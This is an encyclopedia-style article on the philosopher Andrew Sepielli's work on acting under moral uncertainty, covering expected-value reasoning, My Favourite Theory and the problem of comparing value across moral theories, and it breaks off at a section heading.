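# Andrew Sepielli on acting under normative uncertainty

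## Sepielli's question, and his case for weighing moral stakes

In his early work, Andrew Sepielli, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, asked what a person should do when she knows all the ordinary facts but is still unsure what reasons or duties they give her. This kind of doubt is called normative uncertainty. The main case is moral uncertainty, where she is unsure which moral view is true. In a 2009 paper and a 2010 doctoral dissertation, he argued that she should weigh both how likely each view is and how much is at stake if it is true, rather than simply follow the view she finds most likely.

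In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord use an example to distinguish moral uncertainty from factual uncertainty. Alice has £20, which she can spend on a meal out or on four bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. If she doubts whether the nets will reach the children, her uncertainty is factual, and better information about the charity would reduce it. But even if she knows exactly what the nets would do, she may not know whether she has to give up the meal, because she does not know how strong her duties to distant strangers are, and information about the charity won't help her work that out.

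Three terms recur from here on. A *credence* is a person's degree of belief in a claim, from 0 to 1, so Alice might have a credence of 0.3 that she has to donate. A *moral theory*, in this literature, can be a complete system such as utilitarianism (the view that one should produce as much well-being as possible), but MacAskill and colleagues also let the word cover a single consideration, for instance whether killing is equivalent to letting die. The *expected value* of an action is what one gets by taking the value each theory assigns to the action, multiplying it by one's credence in that theory, and adding up the results:

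EV(A) = C(T₁) × V₁(A) + C(T₂) × V₂(A) + …

The *expectation view*, which Sepielli defended, is that under moral uncertainty one should choose the action for which this sum is highest.

### Career and later work

Sepielli earned an undergraduate degree from Princeton in 2001, a law degree from Yale in 2004, and a doctorate in philosophy from Rutgers in 2010. According to the University of Toronto's *Andrew Sepielli* page, he is Professor and Associate Chair of the philosophy department at the Mississauga campus. He has taught at Toronto since 2009, and his 2021 curriculum vitae lists visiting posts at the Australian National University in 2016 and at Oxford in 2019. He published his papers on moral uncertainty between 2009 and 2018.

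Sepielli's later work is mostly in metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and what could make them true. "Moral Realism without Moral Metaphysics" (2016) questions whether someone who believes in objective moral truth must explain what moral properties are like or how they fit into the world that science describes. The abstract on PhilPeople's *Andrew Sepielli* page still distinguishes that position from quietism, the view that moral truths neither need nor allow support from outside ethics. By 2022, in the book *Pragmatist Quietism*, he was defending a quietism of his own. He first likens ethical disputes to disputes that many people would call merely verbal. His model is William James's example of two hikers who argue about whether a man who chases a squirrel around a tree is also going round the squirrel. The answer makes no difference to how the world is laid out. Ethical disputes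 differ in that moral judgments move people to act and to feel, so it matters which answer they accept. Sepielli then appeals to pragmatism, by which he means letting considerations of value guide our thinking, where most philosophers would aim to represent the world correctly. One might object that this assumes value, which was the very thing in need of explanation. In the *Précis of Pragmatist Quietism*, his contribution to a 2024 symposium on the book in *Analysis*, Sepielli replies that any domain that deserves vindication, inside ethics or outside it, is vindicated by considerations of value. This reply is at least consistent, though it will not satisfy a reader who wanted value explained by something else. Moral judgments remain ordinary beliefs on this account, so it seems a person can still hold one with more or less confidence, and the question of the early papers still arises.

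### How new was it?

The early papers were only partly "pioneering," because people had asked the question for centuries and two philosophers had already given something close to Sepielli's answer.

Late medieval and early modern Catholic theologians developed what they called reflex principles, rules for someone unsure whether an act is sinful. The best known is Bartolomé de Medina's probabilism, from 1577. In his 2018 handbook chapter, *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, Sepielli describes it as the view that an action is not formally sinful so long as there is a "reasonable probability" that it is permitted. Pascal attacked the doctrine in 1657, and Alphonsus Liguori was still writing on the problem in 1755. The theologians mainly wanted a standard of blame. Medina's rule, at least in that short form, also ignores the stakes. Once there is a reasonable probability that an act is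 permitted, it doesn't matter how grave the sin would be if the act were forbidden.

The modern discussion began with sceptics. James Hudson argued in 1989 that nobody can hedge between moral theories, because they measure value in different units and no common measure exists for converting between them. Edward Gracely reached a similar conclusion in 1996 and inferred that one should act on the theory most likely to be right. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, finds a principle close to "do whatever is most likely to be right" in a 1992 article by Ted Lockhart. By 2000, in his book *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences*, Lockhart had moved to a version of the expectation view, together with a rule for putting rival theories on one scale. Sepielli reviewed the book for the journal *Ethics* in 2006. In the same year Jacob Ross published "Rejecting Ethical Deflationism",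 which argues that a theory on which our choices matter little should carry little weight in deliberation even if it is quite probable, since we lose little by ignoring it. Lockhart and Ross had therefore both argued in print that stakes count as well as probabilities before Sepielli published his first paper on the subject.

Sepielli's contribution in "What to Do When You Don't Know What to Do" (2009) was an attempt to answer Hudson's problem from inside the agent's own moral outlook. Lockhart's rule imposes a common scale on the theories from outside, whereas Sepielli proposed to find one in a ranking of actions that the agent is already sure of. He later gave up this proposal. He also described the agent's uncertainty as credence in comparative claims such as "A is better than B", rather than in whole theories. This suits the many people who have doubts about eating meat but no opinion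 about Kantian ethics.

Sepielli's dissertation, *Along an Imperfectly-Lighted Path*, tries to set out a single theory of acting under normative uncertainty. The first part argues for the expectation view and answers arguments against it. The second part asks what degrees of value are and how they could compare across rival moral hypotheses. Sepielli then asks whether a person under normative uncertainty is required to take the action that is the best bet. The last part concerns someone who is unsure about morality and also unsure what it is rational to do given that uncertainty. Lockhart and Ross had treated parts of the subject, but few people had attempted a full theory, and few did so for some time afterwards. In 2020, MacAskill and colleagues counted only one book and fewer than twenty articles in modern times that dealt with the topic at length. They also refer readers to the dissertation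 for its discussion of the Catholic debate.

### The argument for expected value

Sepielli's case depends on five premises, and it helps to separate them because critics reject different ones.

1. A person can know all the relevant facts and still have a credence between 0 and 1 in a moral claim.
2. When the facts are uncertain, a reasonable person looks at how much hangs on each possibility as well as at how probable it is.
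3. For the purpose of deciding what to do, moral uncertainty is enough like factual uncertainty for the same reasoning to carry over.
4. The difference in value between two actions on one moral view compares in size with the difference between them on another.
5. The right way to combine probability and size is to multiply them and add up the products.

From these it follows that one should do the action with the highest expected value.

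The first premise seems psychologically accurate, since people do suspect that consequentialism is true without being sure of it. The handbook chapter also argues that such middling confidence can be reasonable. For example, one reason to think it wrong to push a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley is the Doctrine of Double Effect, which treats intended harm as harder to justify than merely foreseen harm. Someone who becomes convinced that the doctrine is false should become more confident that pushing is right, but not certain, because pushing might be wrong for some other reason.

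Sepielli supports the second premise with an example about an asteroid. There is a 1-in-1000 chance that it will hit the Earth in twenty years and wipe out humanity. A device that would deflect it costs a million dollars, and we have to build it now or not at all. We should obviously build it, although the money will almost certainly go to waste. I doubt that anyone would refuse to build it just because the asteroid will probably miss.

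The third premise extends this to morality. If there is some chance that killing animals for food is gravely wrong, perhaps we should stop even though it is probably fine. Sepielli makes similar suggestions about criminal punishment and about how much of our money we should give away. He thinks the two cases are parallel partly because of what it is like to pursue an aim in ignorance. In a 2017 chapter, he describes wanting to do actions only insofar as there are reasons to do them, while being unsure where the balance of reasons lies. He thinks the same problem arises whenever we want to do an action with a certain feature and don't know which of our options has it. We may choose the right one by luck, but we can't simply pick "the one with the feature". We need some other way of choosing, whether we are ignorant about asteroids or about duties.

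The dissertation brings the premises to bear on the most natural alternative, which is to do whatever is most probably right. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.8 that A is better than B by 1 unit of value, and a credence of 0.2 that B is better than A by 10 units. A is probably the right choice, by a wide margin. Now weigh the stakes:

| Possibility | Credence | Size of the difference | Weighted difference |
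|---|---|---|---|
| A is better | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 in favour of A |
| B is better | 0.2 | 10 | 2.0 in favour of B |

B comes out ahead by 1.2. With these stakes, A would be the better bet only if the person's credence that A is better were above 10/11, or about 0.91. At credences of 0.8 and 0.2, B wins only if the second difference is more than four times as large as the first. If the second difference should have been 3 instead of 10, A wins. So the verdict depends on the two differences being in the same units, which the fourth premise asserts and Hudson had denied.

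The fifth premise is less secure than it looks alongside the other four. The asteroid case shows that stakes matter, but not that they matter in exact proportion to their probability, since a cautious rule that gives extra weight to the worst outcome would also require building the device. Sepielli seems to have come to agree. In his dissertation he defends maximizing expected value, but in the handbook chapter he defends only "moral uncertaintism", the looser view that we should treat moral uncertainty more or less as we treat factual uncertainty, whatever the best rule for factual uncertainty may be. This view is easier to defend, and it is enough to rule out the advice to do what is probably right.

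### The defence of My Favourite Theory

This is not enough to defeat every rival view. In their 2014 paper "In Defence of My Favourite Theory", Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defend the rule that one should act on the moral theory one finds most credible and ignore the others. Many people who call themselves Kantians, utilitarians or libertarians already try to live this way. In the case above, if each possibility belongs to one theory, someone following the rule should do A.

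Gustafsson and Torpman doubt that stakes can be meaningfully compared across moral theories, though they do not deny that, if they can, high stakes can outweigh a small difference in credence. Moral theories typically include no rate for converting their units of value into those of rival theories, and a person who divides her credence between two theories does not thereby commit herself to one. Gustafsson gives the example of total and average utilitarianism, which count the sum and the mean of well-being respectively. If one unit of total well-being is set equal to one unit of average well-being, as seems natural, then giving each of eight billion people one extra unit raises the average by one and the total by eight billion. At that rate average utilitarianism would hardly ever affect a decision, and any other rate seems arbitrary. If the "10" in the worked case cannot be meaningfully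 compared with the "1", then the complaint that My Favourite Theory ignores the stakes is meaningless too.

They also claim that My Favourite Theory has an advantage over the rule of doing what is most likely to be right, which Gustafsson and Torpman call My Favourite Option. The two rules are easy to confuse, and they agree when there are only two theories, but they can disagree when there are three. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.34 in a theory that ranks A above B above C, 0.33 in one that ranks B above C above A, and 0.33 in one that ranks C above A above B. Then C is probably better than A, B is probably better than C, and A is probably better than B. If she always takes the option most likely to be right, she will pay a little to swap A for C, a little more to swap C for B, and more again to swap B for A, which leaves her with A and less money. Philosophers call this a value pump.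 A follower of My Favourite Theory avoids it by sticking with the first theory's ranking, unless her favourite theory is itself circular.

It is hard to decide what counts as one theory. MacAskill used prioritarianism to illustrate this. Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, and it comes in many versions, depending on how steeply the extra weight rises. Suppose my credence is 0.9 in prioritarianism, spread evenly over eighteen versions, and 0.1 in utilitarianism. Each version gets 0.05, so utilitarianism is my favourite theory, and I have to follow it even where all eighteen versions imply that doing so is wrong.

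Gustafsson and Torpman count two theories as versions of the same one if and only if you are certain that you will never face a situation in which they prescribe different things. This makes the count definite, but it doesn't remove MacAskill's case, because the eighteen versions may well disagree about some future choice. Gustafsson further replies that if the case seems troubling because following utilitarianism is probably wrong, the objection relies on My Favourite Option, which is vulnerable to value pumps. If it seems troubling because the eighteen versions obviously belong together, then there is a non-arbitrary way to group theories, and My Favourite Theory can use it. The first half of this reply is strong. The second is weaker, since nobody has stated the better way of grouping, and anyone who relies on it has given up the 2014 rule. That rule also has an odd consequence. If I learn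 that I might one day face a choice on which two versions of my favourite theory disagree, the theory splits in two, and I may have to change what I do today about something unrelated.

Gustafsson has since given up My Favourite Theory, for a reason unrelated to counting. Suppose I have a credence of 0.5 in each of two theories, and I know that a new paper contains a strong argument for one of them, but not which one. Reading it will raise my credence in the favoured theory to 0.6. I will then face a choice between Up and Down. On the theory the paper favours, Up will be worth 5 and Down 4. On the other theory, Up will be worth 1 and Down 4. Under My Favourite Theory, I should go Up whichever theory the paper favours.

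If the first theory is true, the probability at the start that the paper will favour it is 0.6 (by the definition of conditional probability, 0.6 × 0.5 divided by 0.5). On that theory, the plan of always going Up therefore has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, while always going Down has a value of 4. By symmetry, the figures are the same on the second theory. So whichever theory is true, I did worse in expectation by following My Favourite Theory, and I could have known this in advance. The calculation never compares one theory's units with the other's, so the 2014 defence does not answer it.

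Gustafsson gets the same result, 5.3 against 6 for the same shift in credence, in a second case where a separate random event fixes the stakes. This addresses the complaint that the stakes in the first case depend suspiciously on the news. I could also settle on the Down plan at the start and stick to it whatever happens, but then I would have to ignore the new moral argument once I had read it, and it is hard to see why a plan I made on one particular day should have that authority.

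Gustafsson thinks the lesson is general. If two theories disagree about two options and we can't compare the stakes, we can say only that one theory is a bit more credible than the other, and it is hard to see what a conscientious person could do except follow that one. Anyone who avoids comparing stakes therefore either ends up with the plan that both theories rank lower or has to let options that are no longer open affect the present choice. A defender of My Favourite Theory has to accept one of these results, along with some verdict about the eighteen prioritarianisms.

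The drawback of maximizing expected value is that it requires an exchange rate between theories. Someone who uses this approach has to supply the rate and accept its implications, including that a theory she finds very improbable can determine her choice if the stakes are high enough according to that theory. Gustafsson still believes that any such rate is to some extent arbitrary. He nevertheless concludes that maximizing expected value might be the best approach we have, because a person who keeps to one rate throughout, even an arbitrary one, will never follow a plan that is worse according to every theory she takes seriously. This is a weaker endorsement than Sepielli wanted. If the rate is arbitrary, so is the 10 in the worked case, and another person with the same credences and a different rate could do A with equal justification.

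## Comparing what is at stake on rival moral theories

The expectation view requires *intertheoretic comparisons*, judgments that a difference in value on one theory is larger than, smaller than or equal to a difference on another.

If a moral theory ranks gambles as well as sure outcomes, its ranking lets us work out the ratio of any difference in value to any other. For example, if getting B for certain is exactly as good as an even chance of A or C, then B lies halfway between A and C. Other odds give other ratios. The ranking provides no numerical information beyond these ratios, so if the numbers 10, 4 and 2 represent a theory's ranking of three actions, then so do 100, 40 and 20, or 15, 9 and 7, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit represent the same temperatures. In general, if the function V represents the theory, so does aV + b, for any positive a and any b.

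The arbitrary zero point (the b) doesn't affect the comparison between options, because it adds the same amount to the expected value of each, but the arbitrary unit (the a) can change which option comes out ahead. In the earlier case, A is better by 1 with credence 0.8, and B is better by 10 with credence 0.2. If we multiply the second theory's numbers by a tenth, it is still the same theory, with the same ranking and the same ratios, but A now comes out ahead instead of B, by 0.8 to 0.2. MacAskill and colleagues call this the arbitrary unit argument, and it applies to any pair of theories.

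Economists face a similar problem when they compare one person's well-being with another's. Hedden points out in *Does MITE Make Right?* (2016) that biology offers them some help. If two patients undergo the same painful procedure, protest equally loudly and show similar brain activity, it is reasonable to treat them as suffering about equally. Moral theories have no biological features to compare, so a common scale for them has to come from somewhere else.

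### Lockhart's principle of equity

Lockhart's remedy was the Principle of Equity among Moral Theories, which treats the best available action in any choice as equally good on every theory, and the worst as equally bad. The one exception is when a theory rates all the available actions as equally right, and then they all count as maximally right. So one can score each theory's best option 1 and its worst 0, place the others in between, and calculate each option's expected value.

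Sepielli (2006), in *Review of Ted Lockhart, Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences*, objected that Lockhart's principle treats theories equally even when they have different amounts at stake. Hedden gives the example of a choice whether to create ten billion people on another planet, each less happy than the average person on Earth by no more than the difference a hangnail makes. One might think that far more is at stake in this choice if total utilitarianism is true than if average utilitarianism is true, but Lockhart's principle rules that out in advance. Hedden doubts that anyone can compare the two theories at all, but he sees no intuitive support for a rule that makes their stakes equal in every choice.

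In *Moral uncertainty and the principle of equity among moral theories*, Sepielli (2013) first raises a more technical objection, which is that the ranking of two actions depends on which other actions are available. Suppose a person has a credence of 0.6 in T1, on which A is best, and 0.4 in T2, on which B is best. If A and B are her only options, A wins by 0.6 to 0.4. Suppose she then gains a third option, C, which is far worse on T1 than either A or B.

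| Option | Score on T1 | Score on T2 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.9 | 1 | 0.94 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

B now scores 0.94 and A scores 0.6. Adding C reverses the choice between A and B, even though nobody would choose C, which is worst on T1 and ties for worst on T2. A defender of the principle might reply that C shows how small the gap between A and B is on T1, but C was just as far below them on T1 before it became an option. If that matters, it also mattered in the first choice, where the principle did not take it into account.

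Sepielli also objected that the principle assigns values inconsistently. In the first choice in the same example, the gap between A and B is as large on T1 as on T2. In the second choice, it is a tenth as large on T1 as on T2, although A, B and the two theories are unchanged.

His third objection is that the principle can lead to courses of action that are dominated by others. Suppose the example is extended to two choices, with the same credences and with each theory's values adding up across the choices. In the first choice, A is better than B by 1 on T1, while B is better than A by 2 on T2. The principle favours A. In the second choice, D is better than E by 2 and better than F by 20 on T1, while E is better than both D and F by 1 on T2. The scores for D, E and F are then the same as those in the table for A, B and C, so the principle favours E. But doing A and then E is 1 unit worse on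 each theory than doing B and then D, because the agent gains 1 and loses 2 on T1, and loses 2 and gains 1 on T2.

In the 2018 handbook chapter, Sepielli traces most of these troubles to the principle being "exogenous", meaning that it imposes a scale from outside without trying to find out how the theories' value differences already compare. What a person should do then depends partly on her choice of scaling method, which seems irrelevant. Lockhart had defended equal stakes as a way of treating theories fairly, but Sepielli answers that moral theories are not the kinds of things one can treat fairly or unfairly. This seems right. Giving voters an equal say matters because they have claims on one another, and moral theories have no such claims.

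One could instead give the best *conceivable* action the same value on every theory, and do likewise for the worst, so that the scale no longer shifts from one choice to the next. Sepielli rejected this version too. Utilitarianism may have no best or worst conceivable action, since one can always imagine more happiness or more suffering. Hedden adds that on some views no action is much better than any other, and stretching these tiny differences to match utilitarianism's largest ones would distort such views.

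### The background-ranking method

To illustrate the method that Sepielli (2009), in *What to do when you don't know what to do*, proposed, he later described someone who is unsure whether to buy factory-farmed meat. She is confident about three other actions:

- A: driving up wages for unskilled workers without harming anyone
- B: buying an alternative to factory-farmed meat
- C: subsidizing cruel treatment of human beings

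She is sure of a background ranking in which A is better than B, B is better than C, and the gap between A and B is much smaller than the gap between B and C. She doesn't know where buying the meat belongs in this ranking. On one view, the purchase is morally equivalent to A because it slightly raises farm workers' wages. On the other, it is equivalent to C because mistreating animals is equivalent to mistreating humans.

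She can now use the background ranking to compare what is at stake on the two views. Sepielli gives no figures, but if the gap between A and B is 1 and the gap between B and C is 20, then buying the meat is better than buying the alternative by 1 on the first view and worse by 20 on the second. On the expectation view, she should buy the alternative if her credence in the second view is above 1/21, or about 0.05.

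The method wrongly assumes that if the ratio of two gaps is the same on both theories, the gaps themselves are the same size. If we multiply every value on the second view by 30, the ratio of the gaps is still 1 to 20, but buying the meat is now worse by 600, and she should avoid it if her credence in the second view is above 1/601. If we instead multiply the values on the first view by 30, she should avoid the meat only if that credence is above 0.6. The original pair of scales and both rescaled pairs fit everything in the background ranking.

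Taking the assumption as a rule leads to contradiction, as Toby Ord and Hedden pointed out. For example, two theories might both rank five actions, V, W, X, Y and Z, from best to worst, with the following gaps between the actions.

| Gap | First theory | Second theory | First theory × 6 | First theory × 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V to W | 1 | 6 | 6 | 0.2 |
| W to X | 1 | 6 | 6 | 0.2 |
| X to Y | 10 | 2 | 60 | 2 |
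| Y to Z | 5 | 1 | 30 | 1 |

The first two gaps are equal on both theories, and the third is twice the fourth on both, so the rule applies twice. The first theory's values must be multiplied by 6 to make the first pair match, but by 0.2 to make the second pair match. These numbers differ by a factor of thirty, and no single number works for both pairs. A person could avoid the contradiction by using only one pair as her background ranking, but she would need a reason to prefer that pair, and the method does not supply one.

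In the 2018 chapter Sepielli says that the method "will not work." According to Hedden, he had already disavowed it in his dissertation, a year after publishing it. In the dissertation he tried to use the links between moral concepts instead. If two theories recommend the same degree of blame for an act, perhaps the reasons against the act are equally strong on both. Hedden is sceptical of this too. One theory may hold that nobody ever deserves blame, because blame would require a kind of free will that nobody has. On some consequentialist theories, how much to blame someone depends on what good the blame would do. In both cases, we can't infer much about how wrong the act was from the amount of blame.

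### Average and total utilitarianism

The contradiction also arises between theories that people actually hold. Hedden compares three worlds that contain one person each, with happiness levels of 10, 4 and 2. On both total and average utilitarianism, the gap between the first and second worlds is three times the gap between the second and third. Under the background-ranking method, we must therefore give these worlds the same values on both theories, say 10, 4 and 2. If each world instead contains two people at the same levels, the ratio is again three to one on both theories, so we must equate these values as well. But if the values of the one-person worlds match, the two-person worlds are worth 20, 8 and 4 on total utilitarianism and still 10, 4 and 2 on average utilitarianism.

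Every population size therefore gives a different exchange rate, and the choice of rate can matter enormously. Hedden imagines a policy that would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion while halving average happiness. If x is the present average, the policy is better by 6 billion × x on total utilitarianism and worse by x/2 on average utilitarianism. At the one-to-one rate given by both Gustafsson's example and one-person worlds, a person should support the policy unless she is more than 99.9999999916% confident in average utilitarianism. Total utilitarianism has "swamped" its rival, a result Hedden calls crazy.

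Suppose instead that raising everyone's happiness by one unit in the present population matters equally on both theories. One unit of the average is then worth 6 billion units of the total, and the loss on average utilitarianism becomes 3 billion × x. The person should now reject the policy if her credence in average utilitarianism is above two-thirds. At that rate, though, average utilitarianism would far outweigh total utilitarianism in choices about small populations.

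Hedden accepts that the balance should shift with the number of people involved, since more is at stake for total utilitarianism when a policy adds more people. But he thinks the point at which one theory starts to outweigh the other is arbitrary, because nothing in either theory fixes it. This objection is better than the one about the long string of nines. An extreme verdict might be correct if the stakes were that unequal, and MacAskill and colleagues report that Hilary Greaves and Toby Ord are inclined to accept that one theory swamps the other. But they can call the stakes unequal only if there is a correct rate for comparing value between the theories.

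MacAskill and colleagues reply that cases like this show only that some pairs of theories cannot be compared, and they offer other cases in which the comparison seems obvious. For example, two versions of utilitarianism might share an account of well-being, but one counts animals and the other only humans. It is natural to think that saving a human life matters equally on both. Ordinary moral talk also seems full of such comparisons, as when we say that Laura used to think stealing from big corporations was mildly wrong and now thinks it is outrageous.

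A sceptic might say that in Laura's case we are only noticing that stealing has moved down her ranking, from the minor wrongs to the serious ones. MacAskill and colleagues answer that a change of rank alone could not explain why it seems sensible to weigh stakes in cases like factory farming. Their reply gives some reason to think that we compare the sizes of differences across moral views, but it doesn't show what makes any such comparison correct.

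### Shared values

Jacob Ross proposed in 2006 that the common scale should come from the values that explain a shared ranking. In the factory-farming case, both views presumably include the same concern for human pleasure and pain, equality and justice, which explains why both rank A above B and B above C. Sepielli thinks this is better than his own proposal because it uses more of the theories' content than just how they rank actions.

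Sepielli doubts that it is enough. Human pain could explain the same ranking, with the same ratios, on two theories and still matter twice as much on one as on the other. Average and total utilitarianism seem to support his doubt, since happiness is the only value on both and we still can't say how many units of one equal a unit of the other. Christian Tarsney has since pursued a similar idea. As *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* summarizes it, if pleasure has value on two theories and beauty has value on only one of them, we can scale the theories so that pleasure counts equally on both. In his dissertation, *Rationality and Moral Risk*, Tarsney (2017) argues that the deeper claims that explain a theory's value assignments should also guide the comparison. That gives us more to base a comparison on, but someone could still ask why pleasure should count equally on both theories.

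Ross also suggested defining comparisons by what they imply for rational choice. On this definition, saying that the choice between veal and a veggie wrap matters a hundred times as much on Peter Singer's theory as on traditional morality means, roughly, that a person who divides her credence between the two theories should order the wrap if her credence in Singer's is above 0.01. This gives the comparison a clear meaning, but Hedden objects that it is circular, since we wanted the comparison in order to find out what such a person should do.

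One can escape the circle by using the expectation view only to extend the judgments a person already has to new cases. This could work because, as Riedener (2015) showed in *Maximising Expected Value Under Axiological Uncertainty*, judgments about which options are better under moral uncertainty can be represented as maximizing expected value if they meet certain standard consistency conditions. Hedden replies that he has few intuitions of this kind to start from. He suspects the same is true of most people, although someone who shares Sepielli's reaction to factory farming has at least one such intuition.

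### Sepielli's answer in 2018

Sepielli's replacement for the background ranking starts from the person's state of mind. He imagines a university student who has never thought seriously about factory farming. She learns how it works, hears the arguments against it, and begins to suspect that it is as bad as cruelty to human beings. She keeps her view of how wrong cruelty to humans is and concludes that factory farming may be terrible, rather than that cruelty to humans may not be so bad after all.

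Sepielli infers that the student is unsure between two specific versions of the theories, on which cruelty to humans is equally bad, rather than between two bare theories that lack a common scale. The comparison is part of what she believes might be true, just as the link between reasons and utility is part of what a utilitarian believes. He thinks we overlook this because the comparison doesn't matter when we are simply deciding which theory to accept, and affects a decision only when we are unsure.

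This is a good description of how many people come to doubt their moral views, and it answers the claim that no moral outlook ever includes a rate for converting to another. It is weaker as an explanation of what makes comparisons true. All versions of one of the student's views rank every action alike and differ only in how they compare with a rival, so someone who became certain of that view would act the same way whichever version she held. If we identify the student's version by how she is disposed to hedge between views, the explanation is circular in the way Hedden found Ross's suggestion to be. If we identify it by what she has in mind, we assume that there is something for her to have in mind, which a sceptic such as Hudson would question. It is also hard to see what evidence could favour one version of a view over another that has all the same implications for what to do.

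In *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison*, Aboodi (2022) asks when a person can justifiably treat her rival views as sharing a unit of value, and describes two people who wonder whether to eat a fish.

The first, Inti, has conflicting intuitions about how much animal suffering matters. If it hardly matters, she values eating the fish at 1 and avoiding it at −1, because avoiding it would frustrate her. If it matters as much as human suffering, she values eating the fish at −6 but still values avoiding it at −1, because her frustration is no better or worse. If she gives the two hypotheses equal credence, eating has an expected value of −2.5 and avoiding has −1, so she doesn't eat the fish. The comparison is legitimate because Inti built both hypotheses herself and used the same unit throughout.

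The second, Extani, cannot decide between the whole theories of W. D. Ross and Peter Singer. Even if each philosopher had given him a table of numbers, he would have no reason to think the numbers were in the same units. Aboodi expects this difficulty to be typical of people whose uncertainty comes from trusting experts or from disagreement with their peers.

Sepielli's student is like Inti, and Sepielli's answer works for people like her. It also implies that the right exchange rate can depend on how a person came to be unsure. Someone who begins as a total utilitarian, then starts to doubt that creating extra people makes the world better, may hold fixed the value of benefits to the people alive today. Her rate would then be close to 6 billion to one in Hedden's example. Another person might start from the one-person case and arrive at one to one. These two people could have the same credences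 in total and average utilitarianism, as textbooks describe them, and still be right to act differently. Sepielli can say that they believe different things, whereas Lockhart could not say this about two people who had merely picked different scaling rules. But Sepielli's answer makes the verdict depend on details of a person's thinking that seem to have little to do with population ethics.

The answer helps much less when two theories have little in common. If only happiness has value on one theory and only virtue has value on the other, no value stays fixed as a person's credence moves between them. Sepielli concedes that in many cases comparisons seem impossible, or too rough to be useful in ordinary moral dilemmas. Riedener holds that comparisons are generally possible but likewise allows that some plausible theories of value may not be precisely comparable.

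A rough comparison can still settle some choices. In the case with credences of 0.8 and 0.2, B has the higher expected value if the second difference is more than four times as large as the first, so a person who is sure only that it is between five and fifty times as large should do B. If she is sure only that it is between one and fifty times as large, the expectation view doesn't determine what she should do.

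## Whether moral uncertainty should change what we do

Even if a person can compare the stakes on rival moral views, her moral doubts may not bear on what she should do. Earlier writers disagreed about how she should respond to the probabilities, but they all assumed that she should respond somehow. Between 2014 and 2016, Brian Weatherson, Elizabeth Harman and Hedden challenged that assumption. Roughly, they held that what she should do depends only on her uncertainty about the facts and on which moral view is true, whether or not she can tell which one is. Harman named the position they rejected "moral uncertaintism".

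### The best try

Sepielli's defence starts from two senses of "ought". Suppose James reasonably believes that a pill will cure him, when in fact it will kill him. He ought not to take it in the objective sense, which depends on what the pill will do, but he ought to take it in a subjective sense, which depends on what he reasonably believes. In *Subjective Normativity and Action Guidance*, Sepielli (2012) defines what a person subjectively ought to do as her best try at doing what is objectively valuable, where "valuable" just means supported by strong reasons.

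Sepielli deliberately uses the word "valuable" rather than "best" in his definition. Suppose A has a 0.51 chance of being worth 100 and a 0.49 chance of being worth minus a million, while B is certain to be worth 99. A is more likely to be the best action, but B is clearly the better try at doing something valuable. Sepielli also keeps expected value out of the definition. He thinks the best try is the action with the highest expected value, but someone who favours more caution about risk disagrees with him about a real question that a definition shouldn't settle.

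Sepielli thinks we need the subjective "ought" because conscious doubt can't guide an action. Suppose a millionaire offers to give $1,000 to a charity of your choice. If you are sure that Oxfam is the best choice, you can name it. But if you half suspect that Oxfam is the best of three charities and half suspect that it is the worst, no option may make more sense to you than the others. Sepielli does not think this feeling of uncertainty is merely a warning that you might be making a mistake. If you have no idea how to answer an exam question, and then learn that a drug caused your feeling of uncertainty, you are no closer to an answer.

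"Do what the true moral theory requires" doesn't help someone who consciously doubts which theory is true. She has to form a view about what to do given the chances that each theory is true, and Sepielli defines this as a view about her best try.

One might object that the subjective "ought" could be useful and still be a fiction. Perhaps we cannot deliberate without assuming that we have free will, but that doesn't show that we have it. In *Subjective and Objective Reasons* (2018), Sepielli answers that the subjective "ought" would at least be worth studying as a useful fiction. He adds that some attempts at doing what one has reason to do are better than others, which is hard to deny. This seems right, but the critics can accept it and still question whether a person's moral views help determine which attempt is best.

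### Harman's father and epistemic probability

In "The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty" (2015), Harman describes a father who begins to suspect that driving is inconsistent with the proper role of women, and so refuses to teach his teenage daughter to drive. If what he should do depends on his moral credences, his refusal may be right in some important sense. Harman rejects that conclusion. She also holds that people are not to blame for subjectively right acts, and that false moral beliefs do not excuse anyone. It follows that subjective rightness cannot depend on moral beliefs.

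Sepielli (2017), in *How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting*, replies that the relevant probabilities are what he calls *epistemic probabilities*, not the father's credences. Someone who is sure that it will rain thinks "It will rain, so I should take an umbrella", not "I believe that it will rain, so I should take an umbrella", because she is attending to the weather, not her own mind. Likewise, someone who is unsure thinks "It will probably rain". The word "probably" expresses her credence without reporting it, and the probability she states is an epistemic probability. "There is a 70% chance that P" can be false even if the speaker's credence in P is 0.7, just as "P" can be false even if she believes it.

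The father has a substantial credence in his view about women, but Sepielli puts its epistemic probability at about zero, because he thinks morality concerns things like pleasure, pain and autonomy, not anyone's "proper role". Sepielli can therefore deny that the refusal is right. He also tentatively suggests that a mistaken theory may excuse someone if the things it values are plausibly valuable. On this view, the father's mistake is a failure of character, unlike the failure of cleverness in someone who accepts a complicated theory with a hidden inconsistency.

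It is unclear how far this reply takes Sepielli from Harman's view that the moral truth sets the standard. When Sepielli says "about zero", he is expressing his own confidence. The father would express a different confidence, and given the chances as he sees them, refusing might well look like his best try. So under the theory, the father is guided by his own probabilities, but we condemn him using ours. Similarly, someone who is certain that eating meat is harmless will say there is no chance that it is wrong, and will conclude, as Harman would, that a person who gives it up to be safe is guarding against nothing.

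In factual cases, we avoid this problem by asking what the available evidence supports. If a doctor cannot tell which of two drugs is poisonous, we don't assess her choice by what we learn later. Sepielli needs some moral truths to be unavailable in the way that her missing evidence is, and in the handbook chapter he admits that these are hard to find. Relative to all the facts, every truth has a probability of 1, so the true moral theory does too. For a coin toss, we can leave out future events and details too small to see, but basic moral truths don't fall into either category. If we can know them by reflection alone, they all seem equally available. Sepielli finds it plausible that some moral knowledge is harder to gain, but he does not work out how. Hedden objects that moral truths are accessible in principle and that ignorance of them is arguably no excuse. Until someone explains which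 moral truths are out of reach, Sepielli can condemn the father, but he cannot clearly say why the moral truth itself isn't the standard.

### Mary, Nora and the orders of subjective rightness

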